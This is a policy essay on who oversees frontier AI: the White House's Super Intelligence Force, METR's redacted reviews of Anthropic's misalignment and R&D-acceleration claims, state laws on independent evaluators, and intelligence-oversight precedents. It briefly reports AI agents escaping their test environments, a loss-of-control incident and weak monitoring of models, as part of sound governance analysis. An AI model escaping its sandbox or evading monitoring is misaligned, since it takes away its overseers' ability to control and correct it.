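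In October Trump gave this informal system a leadership. The Super Intelligence Force has four heads, all of them serving officials:

- Jay Clayton, who became director of national intelligence in August and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, according to The National
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
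- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce

The four officials who lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (CNN, 2026). The Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The Senate confirmed all four men for their other jobs, not for this one. Trump announced the Force in a social media post, and he can end it or replace its leaders the same way.

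The Force has no statutory authority, but this limits it less because each of its leaders has powers of his own. Ferguson, the clearest case, opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments, and he now also helps coordinate the government's relations with OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that receives a friendly request from the Force knows that one of the Force's leaders can issue subpoenas. Congress designed the FTC to be insulated from this kind of White House business, and *Humphrey's Executor* protected that insulation.

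### A morally binding pledge

Ferguson was also present when AI companies signed the White House accord in September. The signatories were Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord is one page long and had no penalties or timetable when the companies signed it.

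Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Schiff answered that there was "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for self-policing to work, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. He meant that a company that slows down for safety can fall behind one that doesn't, even if both would prefer everyone to be careful. A joint promise could in principle solve this problem, but each signatory would need a way to know that the others were keeping it.

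The Force has since set the 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors, but missing it would not break any law. The pledge might still have some legal effect, because the FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, and a company that advertised an audit it never carried out would risk such action. But Ferguson's commission would decide whether to bring that case, and the president can dismiss its members at will.

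### Ministers and the British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute is also close to its government. On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Jade Leung would become the institute's vice-chair. Leung had been the institute's chief technology officer while also serving as the prime minister's adviser on AI. She would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security and take up a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office issued the announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), jointly with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. It mentions no competition for the post, length of term or grounds for dismissal.

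An adviser who also runs the testing can take a worrying result straight to the prime minister. However, Narayan's tribute praised Leung for both building up the institute and establishing AI Growth Zones, which are meant to attract data centres. It is hard even for an honest person to bring the industry in while also finding fault with its products.

This matters less than it would in Washington, because the institute cannot block the release of a model. Its influence comes from its technical reputation, which it would lose if ministers were seen to rewrite its findings. British ministers also face Parliament every week, and a prime minister can lose office at any time by losing the confidence of the House of Commons, while an American president has a fixed term. But ministers can change the institute without Parliament's permission, as they did in February 2025 when they replaced "Safety"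 in its name with "Security" and narrowed its focus. If Britain gives the institute power to block models, it will need rules for appointing and dismissing the institute's head, which nobody has had much reason to write so far.

### Voters and presidents

When Trump dismissed Slaughter, Ferguson defended the president's power to do so as necessary for democratic accountability. The argument deserves to be taken seriously because blocking a model takes a product away from millions of people, and an official whom no voter chose and no elected person can dismiss looks a lot like one of Dahl's guardians. Presidential control also makes it clear whom to blame, whereas the members of a commission can blame one another and the president can blame them all.

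Voters seem to care about AI. In an NBC exit poll in November, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and Trump's party lost both houses of Congress. But elections are an imprecise way to supervise a regulator. People were also voting on prices, wars and other issues, and Trump was not on the ballot and can't run for another term. Voters can also punish a president for a disastrous release only after it has happened.

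The case against presidential control is that a president can use the regulator to help friends and hurt critics. Trump has already intervened for one company's leader. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, when the board was reportedly preparing to remove him, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it directly, as Lau and colleagues report. Although that intervention did not involve a safety test, it makes it easier to imagine a president calling the commerce secretary about one. The June freeze on Anthropic's models raises the opposite worry, that a government could punish a company that had annoyed it. A government could use the same power to protect national security, and without published reasons outsiders would struggle to tell which it was doing.

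An election can give a president a mandate to decide how much risk to accept, but not to settle what a particular model can do. Congress could separate the two without limiting the power of dismissal. It could require the testers to publish their finding, with dangerous details removed, before the secretary decides, and require the secretary to give written reasons for departing from it. The president could still get the model released, but the public would already have the testers' finding.

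Such a rule would have to work automatically. Congress requires presidents to give 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before dismissing an inspector general, the official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a department. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A federal judge later found that this broke the law but did not reinstate them.

Congress can also give some of the enforcement to officials the president cannot dismiss. The July FRONTIER Act set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and let state attorneys general seek them if their states opted in. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and judges with life tenure would hear many of those cases. State enforcement has drawbacks. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has long complained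 of a patchwork of state laws, and attorneys general often hope to win higher office. But a president who wanted to protect a favoured developer would have to persuade each attorney general separately.

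## Outside evaluators: who picks them and what they may publish

Two of the three main bills in Congress would leave the testing of frontier models to independent verifiers. The closest existing equivalent is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies what AI systems can do on their own and whether they could escape human control. No law gives METR access to a company, so it gets access only when a developer invites it, and the developer has a say in what METR publishes. In October and November 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's claims and a much longer investigation of its research.

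### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic periodically publishes a risk report, in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed two sections of the *Risk Report* (2026) published in August. One covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and the other covers AI that speeds up AI development.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it. It cut nothing, and METR changed some wording in response to Anthropic's comments but none of the conclusions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't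 capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Although the review has no redactions, some important evidence is not public, because Anthropic had already removed material from the public version of its own report. Some of the removed examples made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public can read that judgement without seeing the examples behind it.

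The November investigation was much more thorough. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the statement. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR employees. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

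Most of the METR staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. They also found no shortage of data, computing power or ideas that seemed likely to stop further progress within a year. The pace matters for safety because dangerous abilities could appear before anyone had prepared for them.

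### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR had the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. At the top of the report, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and it later included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for questions of this importance.

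McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for them: the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. The second reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to double its pace, a description of the method would help every competitor. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and McCandlish, as a co-founder, has a large personal interest in that lead. An outsider can't tell which reason explains a particular cut.

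Anthropic handled this better a year earlier. For its pilot report on sabotage by its models, it removed text that could help people misuse AI and commercial secrets whose publication would bring no matching public benefit. It showed METR all the removed text and asked whether the cuts were appropriate. METR, which had no shares in the company, weighed the public's interest against Anthropic's and judged the cuts justified on balance in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

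That check had weakened by May 2026, when METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR found that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, but took no position on whether Anthropic should have withheld the missing evidence.

### Reading a redacted review

METR's right to mention redactions matters because readers can learn something when it mentions none. Without that right, a report without alarming findings could mean either that the evidence was reassuring or that the company had removed the alarming parts. When METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together early in 2026, the companies could redact material or withdraw from the exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* nevertheless said that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

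In November the reader learns that a great deal is missing, but can do little about it. The main public evidence is a set of benchmark scores, which had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. METR put the plausible range at 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. On these figures alone, a careful reader could believe that Anthropic had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled its pace. METR settled on roughly double partly because of evidence that nobody else can examine and that its own staff interpreted differently.

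Some of the published evidence is weak. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. These ratings came from interviews and informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR found them hard to interpret.

Readers can misread the section on bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reported METR's finding that no clear bottleneck stood in the way, and thought a simple extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He also complained that Anthropic had redacted the bottleneck analysis. METR was less sure than his summary suggests. Its view of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as Anthropic gave it more detailed information, and an outsider can't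 judge whether another week of access would have changed it again.

But METR also found that Anthropic was less definite in private than in public about how much AI had sped up its research. The company's public report in August acknowledged a large gain but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the company was to a factor of two.

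The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based more on what it expected of future models than on what it had seen in current ones. The review may have hastened the announcement, or it may have made no difference, since McCandlish had already promised a report on the subject within weeks.

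METR could not have required the announcement. An invited evaluator can supply information and ask hard questions, but only the company, its investors or a government can impose consequences.

### Evaluators inside the company

While METR was still at work, Anthropic promised a more lasting arrangement. Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to slow down, and that month Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to "embedding" independent evaluators in their laboratories. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), these evaluators would have "employee-like" privileges and see models before release.

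An embedded evaluator has an advantage over a visitor, who usually examines what the company chooses. An evaluator working alongside staff might notice a problem that nobody had planned to report. For example, when OpenAI's staff advised in June that a suspicious model test could continue, an outsider with the same access might have asked for a second opinion.

It is unclear how much of this Anthropic will allow. It has offered "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues consider vague, and the company would presumably decide what counts as enough. There are already disagreements over what embedded evaluators may publish. Anthropic's first announced partner, Accenture, is also very different from METR. It is a consulting firm, and much of its business is helping other companies adopt new technology, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI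 developers.

The developer still chooses its examiner under this arrangement. It can prefer people whose methods and manner it likes, and evaluators who want to be asked back will know that. METR is the best counterexample, since Anthropic gave it more access after it published an unfavourable verdict on the company's February report. But METR depends less on companies' goodwill than most evaluators do. It lives on donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, and it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A firm that charges fees for its evaluations would risk more of its income by being honest.

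Even so, METR depends on developers for access, and without that access it would have much less to offer its donors. Its record also covers only companies that chose to let it in. A developer with something to hide can refuse, and METR warned in 2025 that its review methods would not be reliable against a company that tried to game them.

A less obvious problem is that evaluators and the staff of frontier companies often know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva on this "cultural or social entanglement". METR, for example, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, has since helped oversee both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't mean that METR softens its findings, but people who share a view of the danger will tend to look in the same places and miss the same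 problems.

### What the law requires so far

American states have moved faster than Congress on outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues survey the laws and bills, some of which are compared here.

| Law or bill | Stage | Who approves the evaluators | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | No body named; auditors must be competent and financially independent | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers |
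| California SB 813 | Enacted in September 2026 | The state's Government Operations Agency | No |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | The Department of Consumer Protection, which can choose up to five for a pilot | No |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | The state attorney general | No |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Yes, twice a year, for frontier models |

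Illinois and California each have only part of a system for choosing outside evaluators. Illinois requires the largest developers to undergo an audit of catastrophic risks, but nobody is named to license or assign the auditors, which apparently leaves each developer to hire its own. The term "financially independent" would rule out an auditor that owned shares in the company, but it's less clear whether it rules out one that hopes for next year's contract. California has an agency to vet evaluators for expertise, independence and sound methods, but its law does not require any developer to use them. A second California law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

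In Connecticut, a company that passes an evaluation can use the result as supporting evidence if someone sues it. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also to look for the most lenient evaluator on the list. The federal draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. If an evaluator carelessly passed a dangerous model, the victims would have no claim against the evaluator, and only the licensing body could impose a penalty.

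Governor Gavin Newsom tried to speed up California's half in September with an executive order. It tells the Government Operations Agency to bring both California laws into effect sooner and to gather experts who will help draft further recommendations. These may include placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies, requiring an emergency shutoff for rogue models, and widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover losses of control like the Hugging Face attack. *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026), an announcement from the governor's office, names four advisers:

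- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who became the first White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment
- Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study and former acting head of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the federal AI Safety Institute

Governor Newsom chose all four advisers, and they can only make recommendations. They have experience in government and the technology industry, and they ask good questions. Goldman, for instance, asked who verifies a laboratory's safety claims. But Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the new governor will be free to ignore their recommendations.

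Congress could also override the states. The June draft would have displaced some state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act that followed it would have the Commerce Department license verifiers to assess the largest developers every six months. Anthropic's own draft bill leaked in October, and thezvi objected in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it would override a lot of state law and was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthropic's draft would let the government act only after an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a model that could help kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion of damage. A finding like METR's, that research had become twice as fast, would not have been enough.

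### Who licenses the evaluators, and who checks their work

Kalkar and colleagues want a separate licensing body to decide which organisations qualify as verifiers and for what kind of work. An expert in AI tutors, for instance, would not automatically qualify to test a model's hacking skills. The body could be a government agency, but they see advantages in keeping it outside government, where elections, budget cuts and civil service pay would affect it less. Their precedent is ABET, a nonprofit that has long accredited American engineering degrees. The four authors work for organisations that carry out or promote AI evaluation, so they stand to gain if the field grows, though much of their plan would make evaluators' work harder.

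They insist that the licensing body must never run evaluations itself, because of the conflict of interest. It would compete for work with the organisations it licenses, and would find it awkward to reject a method its own staff used or to investigate a complaint about a model it had passed. Contrary to this advice, the June draft in Congress would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models, issue the licences.

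Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, take a different view of the testing itself. After studying nine auditing regimes in other industries, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical audits, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle tests that don't need that access and review companies' security and governance. Public bodies in large jurisdictions might need hundreds of staff for their part of the work. The two positions are compatible if one public body tests and another licenses, but both would have to hire from the same small group of experts.

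A licence is weak evidence of the quality of later work, so the licensing body would also check finished evaluations. It would pick some at random, add those where a mistake would do the most harm, and follow up credible complaints. The American board that oversees company auditors works in much the same way. After each check, the licensing body would accept the work, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. If the evidence did not support a conclusion, the verifier would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. A verifier with serious or repeated failures could not take on new work and might lose its licence.

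Suppose a verifier completes 20 evaluations in a year and is too lenient in five of them. If the licensing body rechecks four at random, it has about a 72% chance of picking at least one of the five. If the verifier is too lenient in only one, the chance falls to 20%, and that one might well involve its biggest client, so the body can't rely on random checks alone. In frontier AI, there would be few enough evaluations to recheck nearly all the important ones, provided someone had kept the exact version of the model tested. Leading laboratories release a new version about every two months.

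The licensing body would also ease the problem of redaction, since it would receive every evaluation in full. Regulators and courts would see the full findings when a company had to correct something. If a company refused to hand over evidence, an arbitrator could order it to, and the verifier could publish a finding of "insufficient evidence", so a company could not pass by withholding evidence. The public would get a short statement of what the verifier tested, the result and its limits, which is probably less than METR published in November, even after the redactions. People would have to trust the licensing body, which would have seen everything, instead of trusting METR as they do today.

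Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, a committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest would assign the work. The plan is detailed on almost every other point, but it does not settle who would appoint the licensing body's leaders.

### Chosen, assigned or drawn from a pool

The best evidence on how to choose auditors comes from Indian factories. In the state of Gujarat, plants that might pollute heavily have to undergo a yearly environmental audit, and for years they picked and paid the auditors themselves. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They left about half the plants under the old system. For the other 233, which they selected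 at random, they made several changes together:

1. The experiment assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it did not. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. The average effect was modest, but the state had changed only how it hired, paid and checked auditors.

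The result is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. It also fits the history of the credit-rating agencies before 2008. But the Gujarat rules were introduced together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the fee, the repeat visits or the bonus.

AI evaluation also lacks some of what helped in Gujarat, where an engineer could measure smoke again a few days later and compare the reading with a legal limit. Two competent evaluators can study the same model and disagree about whether it is safe, so it would be hard to pay a bonus for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues would pay verifiers for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

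A good argument for letting a company choose its own evaluator is that it may share more with one it trusts. Anthropic let METR see test scores for unreleased models and interview its researchers, and it might have disputed every document request from an evaluator it didn't know. Leaks are also a real risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its accounts for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. These are reasons to vet evaluators carefully and to let a company object to a particular one, but they don't require letting the company choose.

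When the state assigns evaluators, it replaces the company's influence with its own. An official could send a lenient evaluator to help a favoured developer get its model on the market, or a hostile one to punish a critic. Britain's financial regulator already has a version of this power. It can order an expert review of a firm, at the firm's expense, and either appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm do so.

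A pool with a fixed rule for assigning work protects against both kinds of favouritism. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make developers pay into a common fund. An administrator controlled by neither developers nor verifiers would assign the work. Verifiers would submit their plans for an evaluation, and a committee would judge their competence before comparing prices. If several were good enough, they would take turns or compete for the work under published rules. A developer could object to a verifier only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.

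The pool's weakness is that it is small. Gujarat had enough auditors for a lottery to be useful, but if only three organisations can test a frontier model, a developer can stay on good terms with all three. Part of the fund would therefore pay for training and helping new verifiers start up. Until there are more verifiers, a public testing institute would have to do some of the most sensitive work, as Stein and colleagues recommend, even though its head may answer to a minister.

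On this evidence, a licensed pool is the best of the three options, and adding one to the Illinois law would require only small changes. The legislature could keep the yearly audit and add a fund and a rule for assigning auditors before the first audits begin in 2028. Otherwise, developers will probably pick their own auditors, as the Gujarat factories did.

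## Overseers with access to secrets: intelligence oversight and anonymous members

Readers of METR's redacted reviews of Anthropic have to trust people who saw evidence hidden from the public. Spy agencies posed the same problem long before AI developers did. An overseer who publicly explains how a model broke into a power company's network helps future attackers. But if the overseer keeps the details secret, outsiders can't tell whether the overseer decided carefully.

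Secrecy can cover the evidence overseers see, the decisions they make, or their names. Hiding evidence keeps dangerous or valuable information from people who would use it. Hiding a decision can protect an operation that would fail if its target knew, such as a wiretap. Hiding names protects overseers from threats and bribes. Past and existing oversight bodies have combined these three kinds of secrecy in different ways.

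| Body | Evidence | Decisions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (US) | Mostly secret | Public reports, some with a classified version | Public |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (US) | Secret | Mostly secret, with some opinions released later | Public |
| Peru's "faceless" courts of the 1990s | Partly withheld from the defence | Known to the defendant | Secret |
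| Keyholders of the internet's root key | Public | Public | Public |

### A watchdog without a quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines whether American counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It can read classified files and question officials, but it can only recommend changes. It began work in 2006 as part of the White House. A year later a member, Lanny Davis, resigned and accused the White House of trying to control the content of a report. Congress then rebuilt the board as an independent agency, but it had too few members to operate until 2012.

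The president nominates the five members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and the Senate confirms them for six-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. Members and staff need security clearances, which the executive branch grants, so the government has some control over who inspects its secrets. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written while Joe Biden was president, recommended the board as a model for overseeing the AI that security agencies use. It also listed the board's weaknesses. Only the chair worked full time, and only one member had ever completed a six-year term. In 2023 the board had a budget of $12.3 million and 25 staff, only one of them a technologist. It has to go through the attorney general to get documents from a private company, which would be a serious handicap in AI, where companies hold most of the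 evidence.

Despite this, the board did contradict the agencies. In 2014 it found the bulk collection of Americans' phone records illegal, according to PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. In 2023 it studied Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including messages Americans send them. The board's three Democrats recommended that officials get a court's approval before reading Americans' messages. The Biden administration, though of their own party, opposed the idea, the journalist Eric Tucker reported.

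On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, the White House personnel office emailed two of the board's three Democrats, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Trump had nominated both in his first term. They refused, and he dismissed them. The third Democrat, who chaired the board, was already due to leave, according to The Record. That left one member, Beth Williams, a Republican who had worked in Trump's Justice Department. The board needs three members for a quorum, so it could not open or close a project.

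LeBlanc and Felten sued, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* traces the case. In May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to reinstate them. The court accepted that the law creating the board did not expressly limit the president's power to dismiss members, but found that the board's structure and purpose implied a limit. Six weeks later the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended that order because it thought Congress had to state such a limit clearly. The case was then on hold pending *Trump v. Slaughter*, which the president won.

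The appeals court heard the case in November 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's office and deleted a crucial clause from the law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). A victory for the members would now achieve little, because only LeBlanc, whose term lasts until 2028, could return. Felten's right to stay on ran out in January 2026 at the latest. LeBlanc and Williams would be one member short of a quorum.

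The board's staff have continued to publish reports under a policy from October 2024, when the board still had a quorum, that lets them do so as long as one member remains. Williams has defended the policy. Staff used it to issue the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) in April, shortly before the law was due to expire. They concluded that Section 702 was highly valuable and that recent reforms were working. FBI searches for Americans' information had fallen from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and the staff worried that agents might now be searching too little. Intelligence agency figures released the same day put the 2024 total at 5,518, so searches rose by about a third in 2025.

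The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) welcomed the report's findings as a strong case for renewing the law. But a critic quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) called it "a BethCLOB report", a play on the board's initials, PCLOB. The board replied that its professional staff had followed rules adopted by the full board.

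The staff may well be right about Section 702, but the public has no good way to check, because the classified version went only to the White House, the agencies and Congress. In 2023 readers couldn't see the secret files either, but they could compare the views of a majority and a minority who had both read them. This was their best substitute for the evidence, because a fact was probably sound if members who disagreed about the law agreed on it. By 2026 the board had nobody left to dissent, so readers could no longer make that comparison.

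### A court that hears one side

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide whether the government may spy on particular people inside the United States, and later had it review the rules for programmes such as Section 702. Its 11 judges do this work part time. They are ordinary federal judges with life tenure, so no president can dismiss them.

The Chief Justice of the United States chooses the court's judges without needing anyone's approval. Each judge serves for up to seven years and can't be chosen again, so a Chief Justice who stays in office for longer than that will have picked the whole court. The Congressional Research Service (2014) described complaints that this method was partisan and proposals in Congress to change it, but the Chief Justice still makes every choice. In the method's defence, a president nominated each of these judges to the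 ordinary courts and the Senate confirmed them, so elected politicians have approved every judge, though not for this role.

According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the government normally sends it a draft application at least a week ahead. A lawyer on the court's staff questions officials and writes an analysis for the judge, noting any weaknesses in the application. The judge then signals whether they plan to approve the request, ask for more information, hold a hearing or refuse. The government may then revise or withdraw the application. The person the government wants to watch knows nothing of this, and no lawyer argues on that person's behalf.

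The court received 637 applications for surveillance or searches in 2023–2024. It refused 29 in full or in part and made the government substantially change another 135, together about a quarter of the total. The attorney general's annual figures have generally left out applications that the government corrected or dropped after a judge objected to the draft, so those figures alone make the court look much more compliant than it is.

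The absence of an opponent has nevertheless done harm. From 2006 the court's judges repeatedly approved the collection of almost all Americans' phone records, and they published no opinion explaining why this was legal until after Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. The oversight board then found the programme illegal, and in 2015 so did a federal appeals court that had heard both sides. The judges who approved it were experienced and very hard to remove, but they had heard only the government's case. Appeals helped little because only the government could bring them. The Federal Judicial Center notes that the court created to hear those appeals did not need to meet until 2002.

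In 2015 Congress ended the bulk programme and gave the court outside advisers called *amici curiae* (friends of the court). Under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code, the presiding judges choose a pool of at least five people who know about privacy, intelligence or technology and are eligible to see classified material. A judge must appoint one for any new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds it inappropriate. But the adviser may address only the issues the judge identifies, and sees only the material the judge considers relevant. In 2024 Congress extended the requirement to the yearly review of Section 702, with similar exceptions.

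The advisers have made some difference. In 2025 the government wanted to use Section 702 to investigate drug trafficking. The advisers warned that checks on foreign travellers would then expose more information about Americans, and the government limited what the checks could pass on. The Volokh Conspiracy suggests that these limits may go too far, which is some evidence that the advisers had an effect. An AI board that reviewed secret tests could copy the arrangement cheaply by giving one cleared expert the job of arguing against the developer. It would be safer if someone other than the board decided when to call that expert.

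### Faceless judges

The surveillance court must publicly name its judges. A different judge is on duty each week, but the court doesn't tell the government which one until the close of business on the Friday before. By then the government has already submitted its drafts, so it can't save a weak application for a lenient judge.

In 1992 Peru went much further and let judges hear terrorism and treason cases anonymously, because guerrillas had been killing judges. The judges often sat behind one-way glass and spoke through devices that distorted their voices. Lawyers called them *jueces sin rostro*, faceless judges. Military courts using this system convicted four Chileans of treason and sentenced them to life in prison.

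In *Castillo Petruzzi v. Peru* (1999), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair and ordered Peru to hold a new one. The defendants couldn't assess whether their judges were competent because they didn't know who the judges were, and Peruvian law made this worse by not letting anonymous judges withdraw from a case. The court also objected that the armed forces were judging people they were fighting, so its ruling doesn't rest on anonymity alone. A company waiting for permission to release a model also has less to lose than someone facing life in prison.

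The objection about conflicts of interest does apply to AI. People who oversee AI often have past or present ties to the companies, and without names the public can't spot those ties or learn that an overseer approved three bad models in a row. Anonymity is also poor protection against the people most likely to apply pressure. A developer that deals with an oversight body for months will probably work out who its members are before the public does, and a foreign intelligence service may too.

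Overseers could still be in danger, since a single decision might delay a product worth billions of dollars. An oversight body could publish its members' names but hide which of them is handling a case, as the surveillance court does for a few days, and reveal each vote once the decision is final. It could also ensure that bribing or threatening one member achieves little.

### How many people an attacker must reach

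The internet's root key works this way. When a browser looks up a web address, digital signatures can prove that the answer is genuine, and those signatures all trace back to the root key. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, keeps this key in secure devices at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community who hold keys to boxes containing smartcards, and staff need the cards of at least three volunteers to use the root key. Another seven volunteers hold cards for recovering the key from a backup, and recovery takes five of those cards. ICANN publishes all the volunteers' names and broadcasts the ceremonies live.

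Suppose a group has *n* members and any *t* of them can act for it. Someone who wants to force an action has to bribe or threaten *t* members. Someone who wants to prevent it has to stop *n* − *t* + 1 members, so that fewer than *t* are still willing to act. The last two rows below apply this to an imaginary panel of nine AI overseers.

| Action | Members needed | To force it | To block it |
|---|---|---|---|
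| Use the root key at one site | 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Recover the root key from backup | 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Pause a model for two weeks | 3 of 9 | 3 | 7 |
| Approve a model for release | 7 of 9 | 7 | 3 |

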